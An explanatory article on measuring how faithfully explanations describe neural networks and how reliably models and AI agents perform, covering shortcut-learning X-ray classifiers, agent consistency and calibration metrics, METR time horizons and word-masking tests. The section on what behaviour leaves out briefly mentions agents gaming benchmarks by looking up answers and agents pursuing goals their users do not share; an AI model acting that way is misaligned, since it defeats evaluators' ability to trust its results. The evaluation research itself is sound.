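# How the fidelity of explanations and the reliability of trained models are measured

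## What fidelity and reliability mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Large networks have billions of weights, and reading them does not show why a particular input led to a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI, which many call interpretability, therefore produce explanations, meaning accounts in human terms of how a model arrived at its output. An explanation may be a list of important inputs, a diagram of internal parts or a written argument.

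Reliability is how dependably a model performs as required, over repeated runs and under changed conditions. Researchers measure it by comparing the model with the world or with its assigned task. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reports what the model computes. Researchers measure it by comparing the explanation with the model, not with the world. Many authors call fidelity "faithfulness". Oh and Jin (2026) make the same distinction in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, and add that a faithful account of a reliable model may still misdescribe the world.

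Reliability covers more than accuracy, the share of test cases a model gets right. Two systems that each fail one task in ten have the same accuracy, even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails at random. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat such differences as part of reliability. They also hold that a very capable system can be unreliable while a weaker one is dependable within its limits.

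*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction in different terms. It separates "decision accuracy", whether a system's judgement is correct, from "explanation accuracy", whether the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached that judgement. Either can be high while the other is low. The report also treats detail separately from accuracy, so a short explanation for a lay reader can leave out much of the process and still be accurate about the part it covers.

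### An invented X-ray classifier

In an invented example, a hospital trains a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its technicians lay a small metal tag on the film when they X-ray patients in the chest ward, where most patients have pneumonia, and use no tag elsewhere. The network, called the tag reader below, learns to output "pneumonia" whenever the film shows a tag and "healthy" whenever it does not.

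The hospital tests the tag reader on 1,000 new films. Of the 500 with a tag, 470 show pneumonia; of the 500 without, 30 do. The tag reader is right on 470 tagged films and 470 untagged ones, so its accuracy is 94%. A second hospital uses no tags, so the tag reader outputs "healthy" for all 1,000 of its films. Pneumonia is present in 400 of them, so the tag reader's accuracy there is 60%, even though it misses every patient with the disease.

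Suppose another network, the lung reader, responds to cloudy patches in the lungs and scores 91% at the first hospital and 90% at the second. A hospital that tested only on its own films would buy the tag reader.

Each network comes with a heatmap, which colours the regions of the film that most influence the output. The heatmap marks either the tag or the lungs, which gives four combinations.

| | Heatmap marks the tag | Heatmap marks the lungs |
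|---|---|---|
| Tag reader (94% at home, 60% elsewhere) | Faithful explanation, unreliable model | Unfaithful explanation, unreliable model |
| Lung reader (91% at home, 90% elsewhere) | Unfaithful explanation, reliable model | Faithful explanation, reliable model |

If the tag reader's heatmap highlights the tag, the doctor learns that the network should not be used outside the hospital. If it highlights the lungs instead, the combination is probably the most dangerous of the four, because the doctor now has a reason to trust the network. If the lung reader's heatmap highlights the tag, the hospital may scrap a good model. A better heatmap does not make the network any better at finding pneumonia in any of these cases.

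A model is unreliable only relative to particular conditions. The tag reader would keep scoring about 94% if it stayed at the first hospital and the technicians never changed their routine.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a real case similar to the invented one. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new films from both sites and on films from Indiana. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on films from its two training sites and 0.815 on films from Indiana. Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai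 films (34.2%) than in the NIH films (1.2%), and a rule that ranked patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861.

The team also trained a separate network to identify the hospital a film came from. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the films from each of the two training sites, and its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Those heatmaps explain the hospital-identifying network, so they do not establish what the pneumonia network used.

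A second experiment bears on that more directly. The researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on its own sites and 0.732 in Indiana. With pneumonia in 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients, the score on its own sites rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The more a film's origin gave away about the diagnosis, the more the network exploited it. (Indiana supplied only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures have wide margins.)

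A heatmap can mislead even when it highlights the right region. *Mask of Truth* tested networks by covering parts of medical images and measuring the effect on performance. In its experiments on detecting glaucoma from photographs of the eye, a network could depend on the correct region and still use the wrong feature within it.

### Faithful or merely convincing

The lung heatmap for the model that reads the tag is also plausible, meaning that people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often conflated plausibility with faithfulness. They thought this was dangerous, and gave the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual grounds. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that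 judge.

Testing whether an explanation helps people make better decisions doesn't measure its fidelity either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the highlights that look better, and so do better at their task. The highlights help because they reveal whether the model's output is correct, but they have no connection with its reasoning.

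Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules from this for testing faithfulness. The first is to leave out human judgements of an explanation's quality, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The second is to leave out human-supplied correct answers, because a faithful explanation of a wrong output should look wrong. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review by Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), describes the same confusion. When an explanation looks unreasonable, either the model or the explanation method may be at fault, and people cannot tell which by looking. Yet about one in three of the papers they reviewed offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked sensible.

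Not everyone accepts a complete ban on human judgement. *SIFT* (2026), on the written reasoning of language models, lists audits by human experts among the ways to approximate true faithfulness. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) is closer to Jacovi and Goldberg, arguing that people see too little of the interactions among billions of parameters to judge faithfulness. That seems the stronger position for large networks. An expert can catch an explanation that contradicts the model's visible behaviour, but would miss one that fits the behaviour and gets the computation wrong.

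Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to be useful loses information, so for some inputs it will depart from what the model does. A critic can show that a method is "not faithful" by finding one such input, and many papers had done so. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking instead how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs. Degree matters in the Zech study, where most regions of a typical NIH film were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so a heatmap of the metal token alone would be true but badly incomplete. Jacovi and Goldberg left open how much fidelity is enough for practical use. The formal definition in *SIFT* still treats faithfulness as yes-or-no, allowing only the values 0 and 1.

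### Why fidelity is harder to measure

The tag reader's 60% comes from checking 1,000 outputs against 1,000 diagnoses. Diagnoses can be wrong, and Zech and colleagues had software extract many of theirs from radiologists' reports, but they still provide a reference for checking outputs. Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2021 that decision accuracy had established metrics, while researchers were still developing metrics for explanation accuracy. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that found more than 400 measures of explanation quality, but they see no consensus on how to assess it.

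Anyone who has a network's weights can reproduce every step of its arithmetic. That record is perfectly faithful, but nobody can follow it. Researchers lack a correct explanation that is short enough to follow and uses terms a person can understand.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues separate two kinds of "ground truth": which features determine the right answer, and which features influence the model. If a radiologist outlined the diseased part of each lung, the outline would provide the first kind, but measuring fidelity requires the second. Suppose a model relies on a tag in the image instead of the lung. If researchers scored heatmaps by their overlap with the outline, a faithful heatmap that highlights the tag would score poorly, while an unfaithful one that highlights the disease would score well.

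Researchers have three main substitutes for the missing answer.

**Intervening on the model.** Many explanations, heatmaps included, are feature attributions: they give each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. Such a score implies a prediction about what will happen if that part goes missing. Ablation tests the prediction by replacing an input, or a value inside the network, so as to remove its influence, and then observing the effect. In the notation of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, slightly simplified, the influence of a part S of an input x on a model f is

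influence of S = f(x) − f(x without S)

Suppose the tag reader gives a film a pneumonia score of 0.96. Painting over the tag lowers the score to 0.08, so the tag's influence is 0.88. Painting over the lungs instead lowers it only to 0.95, so their influence is 0.01. Of the two heatmaps, only the one of the tag agrees with these numbers.

An X-ray with a grey rectangle where the lungs should be is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data. The network's output may change because the rectangle is unfamiliar as well as because the lungs are missing, and a single score cannot separate the two effects. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, makes the same criticism of deleting words from a text, and adds that the deletion may also remove useful context.

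Different interventions can also favour different explanations. Suppose a film carries a tag in each top corner, and either tag is enough to trigger the tag reader. One heatmap marks the whole left tag, and another marks half of each tag. If researchers erase everything outside the marked area, the left-tag heatmap scores better, because a whole tag still triggers the output and two half-tags do not. If they erase the marked area instead, the half-tag heatmap scores better, because erasing half of each tag disables both, whereas erasing the left tag leaves the right one to trigger the output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that standard measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders in this way. In their view, neither measure need be defective. The phrase "accurately represents the model"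 does not specify which comparisons to make or how to combine them, so whoever runs the test has to justify those choices for the use at hand.

Researchers can also build test cases for which they know the right explanation in advance. *InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 small networks, each trained to contain a known circuit, meaning a subset of parts and connections that performs a particular task. An explanation method is then tested on whether it finds that circuit. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead construct artificial data, so that they can remove a component such as a bird's wing without leaving an artefact and record the true effect on the model. They found significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods.

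Results on constructed cases may not hold for real ones. Sun notes that such known answers are specific to the tasks and constructions that produced them. *InterpBench* treats its networks as a minimum test, because a method that cannot recover a circuit there will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Success is weaker evidence than failure, since a large network trained in the ordinary way may be organised quite differently.

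To run a **random control**, researchers repeat the analysis on a network or tool with random parts and see whether the score falls. If it barely falls, the original score depended little on anything the network or tool had learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this to sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite another network's internal activity as a few active features out of many. On one test of how much information those features carry, versions with random frozen parts scored within 3 to 8% of fully trained ones. Failing a random control casts serious doubt on an explanation method, but passing shows only that the method responds to something learned, which may not be what its explanations describe.

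### Words with more than one meaning

"Faithfulness" has a second, unrelated use in systems that answer questions from documents. Such a system retrieves passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The answer counts as faithful if the passages support it. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) sets out the formula of RAGAS, a set of metrics for these systems. A judging model splits the answer into single statements, checks each one against the passages, and computes

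faithfulness = supported statements ÷ all statements

An answer scores 0.8 if four of its five statements are supported. *WinSyn* (2026) gives half credit for partial support and instructs the judging model to score grounding in the retrieved evidence, not factual correctness.

An answer can therefore be faithful in this sense but false. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) deliberately creates such cases by replacing names in documents with other names of the same type. In its 99,094 samples, the text conflicts with what a model is likely to have learned in training. If an altered document places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, "Rome" is the faithful answer and "Paris" is unfaithful. The score describes only the model's output. It does not compare an explanation with the model, and a high score is not evidence of how the model computed its answer.

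Some authors use "fidelity" more narrowly, to mean how often a simple model, fitted to imitate a complex one, gives the same output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that matching outputs does not guarantee a correct account of how the complex model produces them.

"Robustness" also has two meanings. Rabanser and colleagues use it for a system whose performance holds up when its input or surroundings change. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses it for how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. "Explanation stability" is a clearer name for the second meaning, and it leaves "robustness" for models. A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. A tool that marked the lungs on every film, whatever the network, would be perfectly stable but wrong about the tag reader every time. A sudden change in an explanation may be correct, because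 the model's own output can change sharply between two inputs that look almost alike.

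## Measuring the reliability of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It picks an action, such as a web search or a change to a database, receives the result, and repeats this until it returns an answer. Developers usually test agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known solutions, and report the share of tasks the agent solves in one run. An airline considering an agent to handle refunds would also want to know whether two customers with the same claim get the same decision, whether a typing error changes the outcome, whether the agent's stated confidence indicates how likely it is to be right, and how much damage its mistakes do.

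Rabanser and colleagues based their measures on four concerns they found recurring in aviation, nuclear power, car safety, rail and process control: consistency (repeatable behaviour under identical conditions), robustness (stable performance under changed conditions), predictability (confidence that matches results) and safety (limited harm when something goes wrong). They measure these with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

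Engineers traditionally define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition cannot yet apply to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, users can ask for almost anything, and the websites and software around an agent keep changing. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) are less willing to wait, and argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only with a defined failure, specified operating conditions and documented evidence. Both groups want formal definitions eventually, so they disagree mostly about timing. For now, the scores below describe behaviour on particular benchmarks and are not failure rates for agents in use.

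### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two agents each attempt the same ten tasks five times. Agent A always solves six of the tasks and never solves the other four. Agent B solves every task 60% of the time. Both have an accuracy of 60%. To tell them apart, Rabanser and colleagues compute

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent solves a given task. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which is largest (0.25) when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if successes and failures split evenly.

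For Agent A, p is either 1 or 0, and both values give a score of 1. For Agent B, three successes in five runs give p = 0.6 and a score of 0.2² = 0.04.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| Chance of solving a task five times running (average) | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Chance of solving a task at least once in five tries (average) | 0.60 | 0.99 |

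Agent A is easier to deploy because its owner can find the four tasks it fails and give them to a person, whereas Agent B has no tasks it can be trusted to complete every time. But Agent B does better in the last row, so a programmer who can check each answer automatically and rerun the agent would much prefer it, because with retries it succeeds nearly every time.

Outcome consistency has two quirks that matter for reading the results. It gives full marks for dependable failure, so an agent that never solves anything scores 1. And five runs are few. The 0.04 assumes exactly three successes on every task, but a real Agent B would solve some tasks five times and others once or twice, and on average its measured score would be about 0.23. The metric therefore flatters erratic agents when runs are scarce. (An earlier preprint also contained an error in this calculation, which readers spotted,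 so outcome-consistency figures quoted from it may be wrong.)

The remaining consistency metrics compare how an agent reaches its answer on different runs. If an agent searches, opens a file and then calculates on one run, but opens the file, searches and then calculates on another, it has used the same mix of actions in a different order, so its consistency on the mix is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits. Dividing this by the sequence length of three and subtracting the result from 1 gives a consistency of 0.33 on the order. Resource consistency falls as cost, time or the number of calls varies more between runs.

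Some applications don't need high consistency. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would work poorly if it produced the same ideas every time.

### Changed conditions, stated confidence and harm

Robustness is a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions

with a cap at 1. An agent that falls from 60% to 48% when users reword their requests scores 0.8. The division is meant to take out general ability, so that a weak agent can score well if it loses little. The researchers apply the ratio to reworded instructions, to faults such as timeouts, and to changes of format in the agent's surroundings, for instance a database that starts returning "2:00 PM" where it used to return "14:00:00".

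To measure predictability, they show the agent the record of its own run and ask it for a confidence score from 0 to 100. They chose this crude method because people who use commercial models through standard interfaces usually have no better one. They then compare the scores with the agent's results in three ways.

**Calibration** is agreement between stated confidence and how often the agent is right. The researchers sort tasks into groups by confidence and compute

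calibration = 1 − sum over groups of (share of tasks in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

The sum is called the expected calibration error. If Agent A reports 60% confidence on all ten tasks, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers to trust.

**Discrimination** is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. This is the AUC, which Zech and colleagues also used to score their pneumonia network.

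**The Brier score** combines the two. With the outcome written as 1 for success and 0 for failure,

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

Agent A's uniform 60% confidence gives it a Brier score of 0.76. If it instead reported 95% on the six tasks it solves and 5% on the four it fails, its calibration would fall to 0.95, but its discrimination would be perfect and its Brier score would rise to 0.998. The second set of confidence reports is more useful, which is a good reason to prefer the Brier score to calibration alone. Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score when they summarise predictability.

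The scale is unintuitive, since an agent that reports 50% confidence on everything scores 0.75. The score also rises with accuracy, so an agent that succeeds 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence scores about 0.95 without any ability to spot its own failures. The paper presents its metrics as independent of accuracy, but this one is only partly independent.

Safety follows the classical definition of risk, probability times severity:

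safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A language model, GPT-4o, reads the record of each run and checks whether the agent followed rules such as verifying a customer's identity or refunding the correct amount. The worst violation in a task counts as 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because Rabanser and colleagues argue that the danger lies in rare extreme cases, which averaging hides, and that safety should be a hard limit instead. For example, an agent that behaves well on 99 tasks and wipes a customer database on the hundredth gets a safety score of 0.99, which would raise almost any agent's average. The safety score itself has the same problem, because four trivial slips in a hundred tasks also give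 0.99. Anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent should therefore look at the count of severe violations before the score.

### What fifteen models scored

The study tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The 165 questions from GAIA require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, with a second program playing the customer. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study uses only the other 26. Each task therefore accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy.

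Each agent attempted each task five times. Where the model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature (the amount of deliberate randomness in choosing words) to zero, so that runs varied only because of factors such as hardware rounding and server load. They warn that this may overestimate reliability, since an agent tuned for accuracy might need some randomness. They also had GPT-4o reword every task five times in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations, and they injected faults into 20% of the agents' tool calls.

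Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of actions makes it easier for agents to behave consistently, while the open web used in GAIA gives them more ways to go wrong.

Outcome consistency was low for all models, even the best. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task and does not always use the same one. Some models were also more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions than on its easy ones, but this may not be a strength, because a model that fails a question on every run gets full marks for consistency.

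In the robustness tests, most models coped well with faults and changed formats but varied widely in how they handled reworded instructions, especially on GAIA. The paper describes it as counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than rephrasing. Part of the explanation may be that the fault test is mild. In the published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about one injected fault in ten, or 2% of all calls, would reach the agent. The rewording test may be too harsh. GPT-4o was told to preserve every detail when it reworded the instructions, but the only filter the paper describes removes formatting debris and very short versions, so a few of the failures may come from rewordings that lost information.

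Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, although every agent remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but from a low base, and for most models there, discarding the least confident answers raised accuracy no more than discarding answers at random. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated, and in some of the newest models it got worse. A model with good calibration but poor discrimination can estimate its overall success rate correctly, but its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong.

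Faulty benchmarks also distort these figures. The researchers found noticeably better calibration on the 26 verified tasks than on the original 50. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

The newest models violated safety rules much less often than earlier ones, and severe violations were uncommon. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The judge, GPT-4o, is older than most of the models it assessed, and the paper lists reliance on it as a limitation.

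The newest model in the study is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released on 19 May 2026. The results predate OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the finding of small gains may not apply to them.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that reliability needs separate measurement until agents are perfectly accurate, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They concede that separate measurement would be unnecessary at 100% accuracy, since an agent that solves every task is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always reports full confidence. But they point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

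Each side is partly right. At 60% accuracy, outcome consistency can be anything from 0.04 to 1, as with Agents A and B. At 90% it must lie between 0.64 and 1, and at 99% between 0.96 and 1. The objection therefore gets stronger as accuracy rises, but only for the tasks, wording and conditions tested. High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee any minimum performance when a user rephrases the request. Small error rates also add up over long jobs. An agent that gets each of 100 independent steps right 99% of the time completes all of them in only 37% of attempts.

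### Easy questions asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tests the newer models at the high accuracies where the objection should be strongest. The 18 models answered 544 questions without tools. The questions are meant to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

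Every model answered every question six times. The repeated-success score for a question, written pass^4, is the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct:

pass^4 = (ways to choose 4 of the correct answers) ÷ (ways to choose 4 of all 6)

A question's score is the chance that four answers drawn at random from its six are all correct. If five of the six are correct, the score is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. The family score is the product of its four questions' scores, which is the chance that all 16 drawn answers are correct. The test is severe, because one wrong answer among a family's 24 cuts the family score from 1 to 0.33.

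The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. Their family scores averaged 86%.

| Model | One try | Same question, four times running | Whole family, 16 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low reasoning effort | 94.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
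| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort behaves much like Agent A. Its score drops only 0.3 points when it has to answer the same question correctly four times, so the few questions it misses are nearly always the same ones. With less reasoning, it behaves more like Agent B. It still solves about as many questions at least once in four tries (97.9% at either setting) but does so less dependably, so extra reasoning improved this model's consistency more than it added new ability.

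Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall in family scores came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. The family score therefore mixes consistent failure with inconsistency, whereas outcome consistency measures only inconsistency and would give full marks for six failures out of six. Kelly and colleagues conclude that top models rarely fail for lack of underlying capability, because these models get at least one of a family's 16 answers right in nearly every case. That seems too generous, since a model can meet this standard while failing one of the four variants every time. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which drew 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three variants together drew 11. Something about that variant was too hard for them, even if they had the general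 skill. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

The 86% comes only from questions that at least one model from an earlier group had answered incorrectly, so the failure rate on everyday questions is probably lower. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on one try. They were not asked to answer each question 16 times, so the test does not establish that people are more consistent.

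### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The 50% time horizon, a widely quoted measure of progress in agents, uses a much lower standard of success. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

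METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is far shorter than the 50% one. It fits a curve to each model's success rate against task length and reads off the length at which the curve crosses the chosen rate. In a note on its methods, METR (2026) gives the formula

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. Those figures imply a β of about 0.6. If the same curve held at 99% success, the horizon would be roughly 20 seconds.

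METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could swing the result. Even the 80% horizon is sensitive to models' occasional failures on very short tasks, because the fitted curve assumes near-certain success on them. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because the new curve was steeper and dropped off sooner on long tasks.

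The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. This doesn't contradict the small gains in reliability that Rabanser and colleagues found, because an 80% horizon still measures accuracy. A model could reach it by always solving four-fifths of the tasks of a given length and never solving the rest, or by solving each one 80% of the time. On tasks near the limit of GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the remainder only some of the time. Longer 80% horizons are therefore good evidence that agents can handle longer tasks, but weak evidence that an agent will get the same result each time it attempts a task.

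### What behaviour leaves out

All of these scores are computed from answers, actions and stated confidence, not from how the model arrived at them. The tag-reading model from the X-ray example would have an outcome consistency of 1, since it gives the same film the same diagnosis every time. Agents can take shortcuts too. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an agent might look up a benchmark's answers online instead of working them out. They also point out that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share. Repeating the same tests would not expose a flaw that those tests never trigger.

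Pan and colleagues propose defining failure by an agent's process as well as its answer. A correct answer that follows invalid reasoning would count as a failure, and an agent that notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person would count as a success. They also accept that a model's written reasoning may not be the process that produced its answer. An evaluator who applied their rule would therefore need to know how faithfully the written reasoning reflects that process, and repeated runs cannot establish this.

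## Masking words in two toxic-comment classifiers

A text classifier sorts texts into fixed categories, such as toxic and harmless comments. Researchers usually explain its answers with a feature attribution, which gives each word a score for its influence on the output. They usually test the attribution by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how much the output changes. Some researchers have also used this test to compare models. They apply the same attribution method to two classifiers and conclude that the one that scores higher on the test is easier to interpret. Yoo and Qi did this in 2021 with BERT, a language model from Google, and RoBERTa, a later variant with an improved training procedure. RoBERTa scored much lower, and they suggested that it might be less interpretable.

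In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) argued that such gaps come from how each model responds to damaged text. Their clearest example is two classifiers that detect toxic Wikipedia comments about equally well.

### Scores from removed words

Researchers usually mask a word, which means that they put a neutral placeholder (a blank) in its place. They mask the top-ranked word and run the classifier, then mask the second word as well and run it again, and so on. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, averages the fall in the classifier's confidence over these steps:

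AOPC = sum over k from 1 to L of [f(x) − f(x with the top k words masked)] ÷ (L + 1)

Here f is the probability the classifier assigns to the answer it gave for the full text x, and L is the number of words masked. The extra 1 counts the starting point, where the drop is zero. The tester averages the result over all texts. On a plot of probability against words masked, AOPC corresponds to the area between the curve and its starting level. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) divides by the number of steps alone, which gives slightly higher scores.

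Two standard measures apply AOPC in opposite orders:

comprehensiveness = AOPC, masking from the highest-ranked word down

sufficiency = AOPC, masking from the lowest-ranked word up

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness because the first steps remove the words the model depends on. It also has low sufficiency because, when the order is reversed, the first steps remove only words that don't matter to the model.

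Crothers and colleagues mainly use a simpler measure, which they call fidelity. They mask words from the top of the ranking until the classifier changes its answer:

fidelity = 1 − average over texts of (words masked when the answer flips ÷ words in the text)

A ten-word text that flips after two masked words scores 0.8. A text that never flips scores 0, however good the attribution is.

One example is a phrase from a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". The attribution method, integrated gradients, raises the input in small steps from zero to its real values and adds up the output's response. It ranked "beautiful" first, then "images", then "solemn".

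| Words masked so far | Probability of "positive" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 0 |
| beautiful | 97.6% | 1.5 |
| + images | 96.4% | 2.7 |
| + solemn | 71.7% | 27.4 |
| + The | 86.0% | 13.1 |
| + and | 94.8% | 4.3 |

The drops add up to 49 percentage points, so AOPC over five steps is 0.490 ÷ 6, or about 0.08. (Dividing by five gives 0.10.) Fidelity is 0 because the answer never changes. Yet the attribution ranked the three influential words highest, since the classifier's confidence is lowest when only those three are masked. The large drop at "solemn" doesn't prove that it mattered most, because one favourable word may be enough to keep the probability high, and "solemn" was the last one masked.

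Confidence then recovers as the remaining words disappear. This classifier seems to default to "positive" when the input is nearly empty. For example, it gives the single word "words" a 94.6% chance of being positive. A positive review therefore starts with the default label, and its label may never flip.

The score also depends on how the words are removed. When Crothers and colleagues deleted them outright instead of leaving blanks, the probability never fell below 88.0%, and the same formula gives an AOPC of about 0.04. That is half the earlier score, although the classifier, sentence and attribution are the same.

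### BERT and RoBERTa on Wikipedia comments

The main experiment used eight ready-made classifiers, one BERT and one RoBERTa for each of four datasets. Crothers and colleagues measured performance by macro F1. For each category, F1 combines the share of cases that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that category that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores over the categories. It is more informative than accuracy when one category is rare. On the Wikipedia data, a classifier that labeled everything harmless would be 91% accurate but have a macro F1 of only about 48.

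| Dataset | Macro F1 (BERT / RoBERTa) | Fidelity (BERT / RoBERTa) | Answer never flipped (BERT / RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9% / 86% |
| Civil Comments (online comments) | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88% / 94% |
| Film reviews | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35% / 35.5% |
| Tweets on climate change | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5% / 14% |

On Wikipedia comments, the classifiers' F1 scores differ by less than half a point, but BERT's fidelity is two and a half times RoBERTa's. Most of the fidelity gap comes from comments on which masking words never changed the classifier's answer. RoBERTa's answer stayed the same on 86% of the comments even with every word masked, and each of those scored 0 for fidelity.

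A classifier is usually right to keep its answer when words are masked, because 90.84% of the comments in this dataset are harmless and masking words in a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. The test assumes that an answer should change once its most important words are gone. That is reasonable for a toxic comment whose toxicity lies in one insult, but not for a comment that is harmless simply because it contains no insult.

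BERT's label flipped on 91% of the comments, but only about 9% of comments in the dataset are toxic. If the tested sample had a similar mix, around four-fifths of all the comments must have been harmless ones that BERT relabelled as toxic once enough of their words were blank, so its advantage in fidelity consists largely of these errors.

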